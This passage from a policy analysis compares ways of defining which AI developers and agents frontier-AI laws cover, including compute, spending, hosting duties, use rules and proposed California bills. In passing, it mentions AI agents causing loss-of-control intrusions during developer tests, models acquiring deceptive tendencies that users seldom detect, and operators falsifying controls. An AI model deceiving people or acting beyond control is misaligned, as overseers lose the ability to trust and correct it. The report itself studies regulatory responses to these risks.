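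The ratings describe the underlying technology, not whether it would work as regulation, and they depend partly on judgement. A second rater checked seven of the twenty, agreed on five, and rated the other two one step more cautiously.

Of the six triggers, this one depends most directly on what the agent does in use, regardless of how much compute was used to train the model. The host can see how many tokens the start-up's agent uses and often which tools it calls, and could refuse to let it run certain commands without a person's approval.

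Ansari tested each mechanism against twelve combinations of an adversary's role and ability. Rules on agents' actions were adequate in two combinations, partly adequate in four, inadequate in three and inapplicable in three. No mechanism was adequate against a state-level operator, which could switch off or falsify its own controls. Fine-tuning can remove controls inside the model, though controls on the platform may survive. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers has no host to monitor them.

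Monitoring each request also intrudes on users' privacy far more than monitoring a few training runs does. A regulator could limit the intrusion by starting with token counts, which show how much a customer uses a model but not for what purpose. It could then ask hosts to look more closely only at very long unattended runs. This would flag some attackers, but also a great many programmers who leave coding agents running overnight.

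### Regulating particular uses

A law could regulate what an agent does, whatever model it uses. For example, it might require a person's approval before any agent transfers money or alters a bank's records. Such a rule would directly control whether agents may act without approval, and it would apply to the start-up, the larger company and a business running an open-weight model in its own offices.

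Ball and Ramakrishnan think this approach can easily cost more than the alternatives. They cite HB 1709, a Texas bill under consideration until March 2025, which would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that materially affected people's access to services or jobs. On their reading, an employer might have needed an assessment just to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm chooses who sees the ad. Legislators had proposed the same basic framework in at least a dozen states.

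A short list of dangerous permissions would avoid most of the burden that came from the Texas bill's breadth, but it would cover only dangers that legislators have thought of. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that a model's users can seldom detect deceptive tendencies it acquired in training, and that some harm may occur before anyone uses the model. The intrusions of 2026 support this, since the intrusions happened during developers' own tests, where a rule about customers' bank records would not have applied.

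Maldonado prefers to reserve frontier laws for exceptional capabilities and leave harms that depend on use, such as discrimination or misuse of personal data, to other laws. Autonomous attacks on networks are hard to place in either category because they depend on both capability and use. A bank may hire someone to test its defences with the security agent, but the same agent is dangerous if used against a bank that has not agreed to a test.

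### The triggers compared

| Trigger | Can a developer know in advance? | Can outsiders check? | Does it reach other companies' agents? | Who bears the burden? | Is the security agent's developer covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference compute | No, it depends on use | Partly, from token records | Only through the model's developer | Developers of possibly hundreds of models | Yes |
| Lower threshold for reasoning models | Yes | Mostly | Only through the model's developer | Fewer than 40 organisations in 2024, more now | Yes |
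| All development | Roughly | Yes, with itemised reports | Only formal partners | Somewhat more developers than now | Probably, but not because of its agent |
| Company spending | Yes | Yes, from accounts | Only if the builder spends enough itself | Five to ten US firms at the frontier | No, at $1 billion |
| Measured capability | Not until it has run the tests | Yes, with access to the model | If the definition covers systems | Few firms covered, more tested | Depends on the test |
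| Where the model runs | Yes | Partly | Yes, if a provider hosts the model | Large hosts, and customers who must identify themselves | Yes |
| Particular uses | Usually | With difficulty | Yes | Few or thousands, depending on the list | Only for a listed use |

A trigger based on company spending keeps most of the practical advantages of one based on training compute, and it works much better for a large developer that keeps adding tools to its models. It misses small developers and independent builders. Duties on hosts would fill much of that gap, so the two would work better together than either would alone. They would still miss an agent that uses an open-weight model and runs on its owner's computers. A rule about uses would legally apply to that agent, but a criminal would ignore it.

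Counting inference compute is probably the least workable option, though it looks like the smallest change to the present laws. Ord's lower threshold gives much the same coverage and requires far less measurement.

### How the present definitions can change

None of the existing laws is fixed, but they differ in who can change the definitions and in which direction.

California's Department of Technology must make its first annual recommendations on the definitions in SB 53 by 1 January 2027. It can only recommend changes, so the legislature would have to pass a new act to make any. Under the vetoed SB 1047, a state agency would have updated the definition of a covered model by regulation every year, subject to a board's approval, according to the California Legislature's digest of the bill.

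The criteria for California's review stress early notice, simplicity and outside verification. They count heavily against a trigger based on customers' inference compute or on capability tests, and favour one based on company spending. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues likewise treat which companies the law should cover as one of the choices California still faces.

The European Commission has more freedom. It can use delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation, to amend the Act's thresholds and add benchmarks and indicators to reflect advances such as better algorithms and more efficient hardware. It could lower the threshold of 10^25, or add benchmarks that providers must run with tools. It could not use this power to shift the Act's focus from models to companies or uses.

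Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending but could not lower them. The thresholds would be reviewed at least every two years to determine whether an increase was warranted, and a new threshold would take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication.

This would address Maldonado's complaint that a threshold meant for a handful of models will soon cover hundreds, but not her complaint that dangerous models may fall below it. The bill also seems to contradict itself. It tells the Under Secretary to set thresholds that include the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, taking account of more efficient algorithms. But if better algorithms or stronger scaffolds made models trained with 5 × 10^25 operations dangerous, only Congress could lower the threshold to include them.

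### California's December 2026 bills

California's legislature may act before the department's recommendations have had much effect. On 7 December 2026 Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the Assemblymember who had questioned whether anyone was complying with SB 53, introduced a bill to strengthen it. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's office (2026), in *The AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act*, describes four changes that bear on agents:

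- A "large" frontier developer would be one that spends more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development. SB 53 uses revenue of more than $500 million.
- Incident reports would cover loss-of-control incidents like those of the summer, with a deadline of 24 hours, or one hour if lives were at imminent risk.
- Developers would have to assess frontier models for catastrophic risk before using them internally as well as before release.
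- The state would assign evaluators to work inside large frontier developers.

The spending test resembles Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal, with a threshold one-tenth as high, and it would cover well-funded laboratories that sell very little. But the bill applies to "frontier developers", which the office describes as companies that train the most advanced models, and the office's summary mentions no change to the compute threshold. Washenko (2026), in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*, reports that the bill would cover more companies and extend to model development. The new spending test and the assessments before internal use could explain both changes.

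If the bill keeps SB 53's definition of a frontier model, it would still not cover the security agent's developer, despite that developer spending four times the new limit. The bill would have much more effect on models already above the threshold. An evaluator inside the company could see the tools that staff attached to a model in July without waiting for a product launch in October, and the company could no longer treat a break-in like the one at Hugging Face as too minor to report.

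Senator Josh Becker introduced a second bill on the same day, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act. It would require large frontier developers to publish monthly, independently verified reports on how they divide their computing power between risk mitigation, research and development, and serving customers, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*. It would also cap the computing power they use to build more capable systems. The reports would show whether a developer was shifting computing power from training to inference, but monthly totals would not distinguish a million short chats from a few agents working for days.

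Both bills could conflict with the FRONTIER Act's limits on new state obligations. If Congress passed the July version of that act, California might lose the power to extend its law to smaller models while federal officials gained only the power to exclude more of them.
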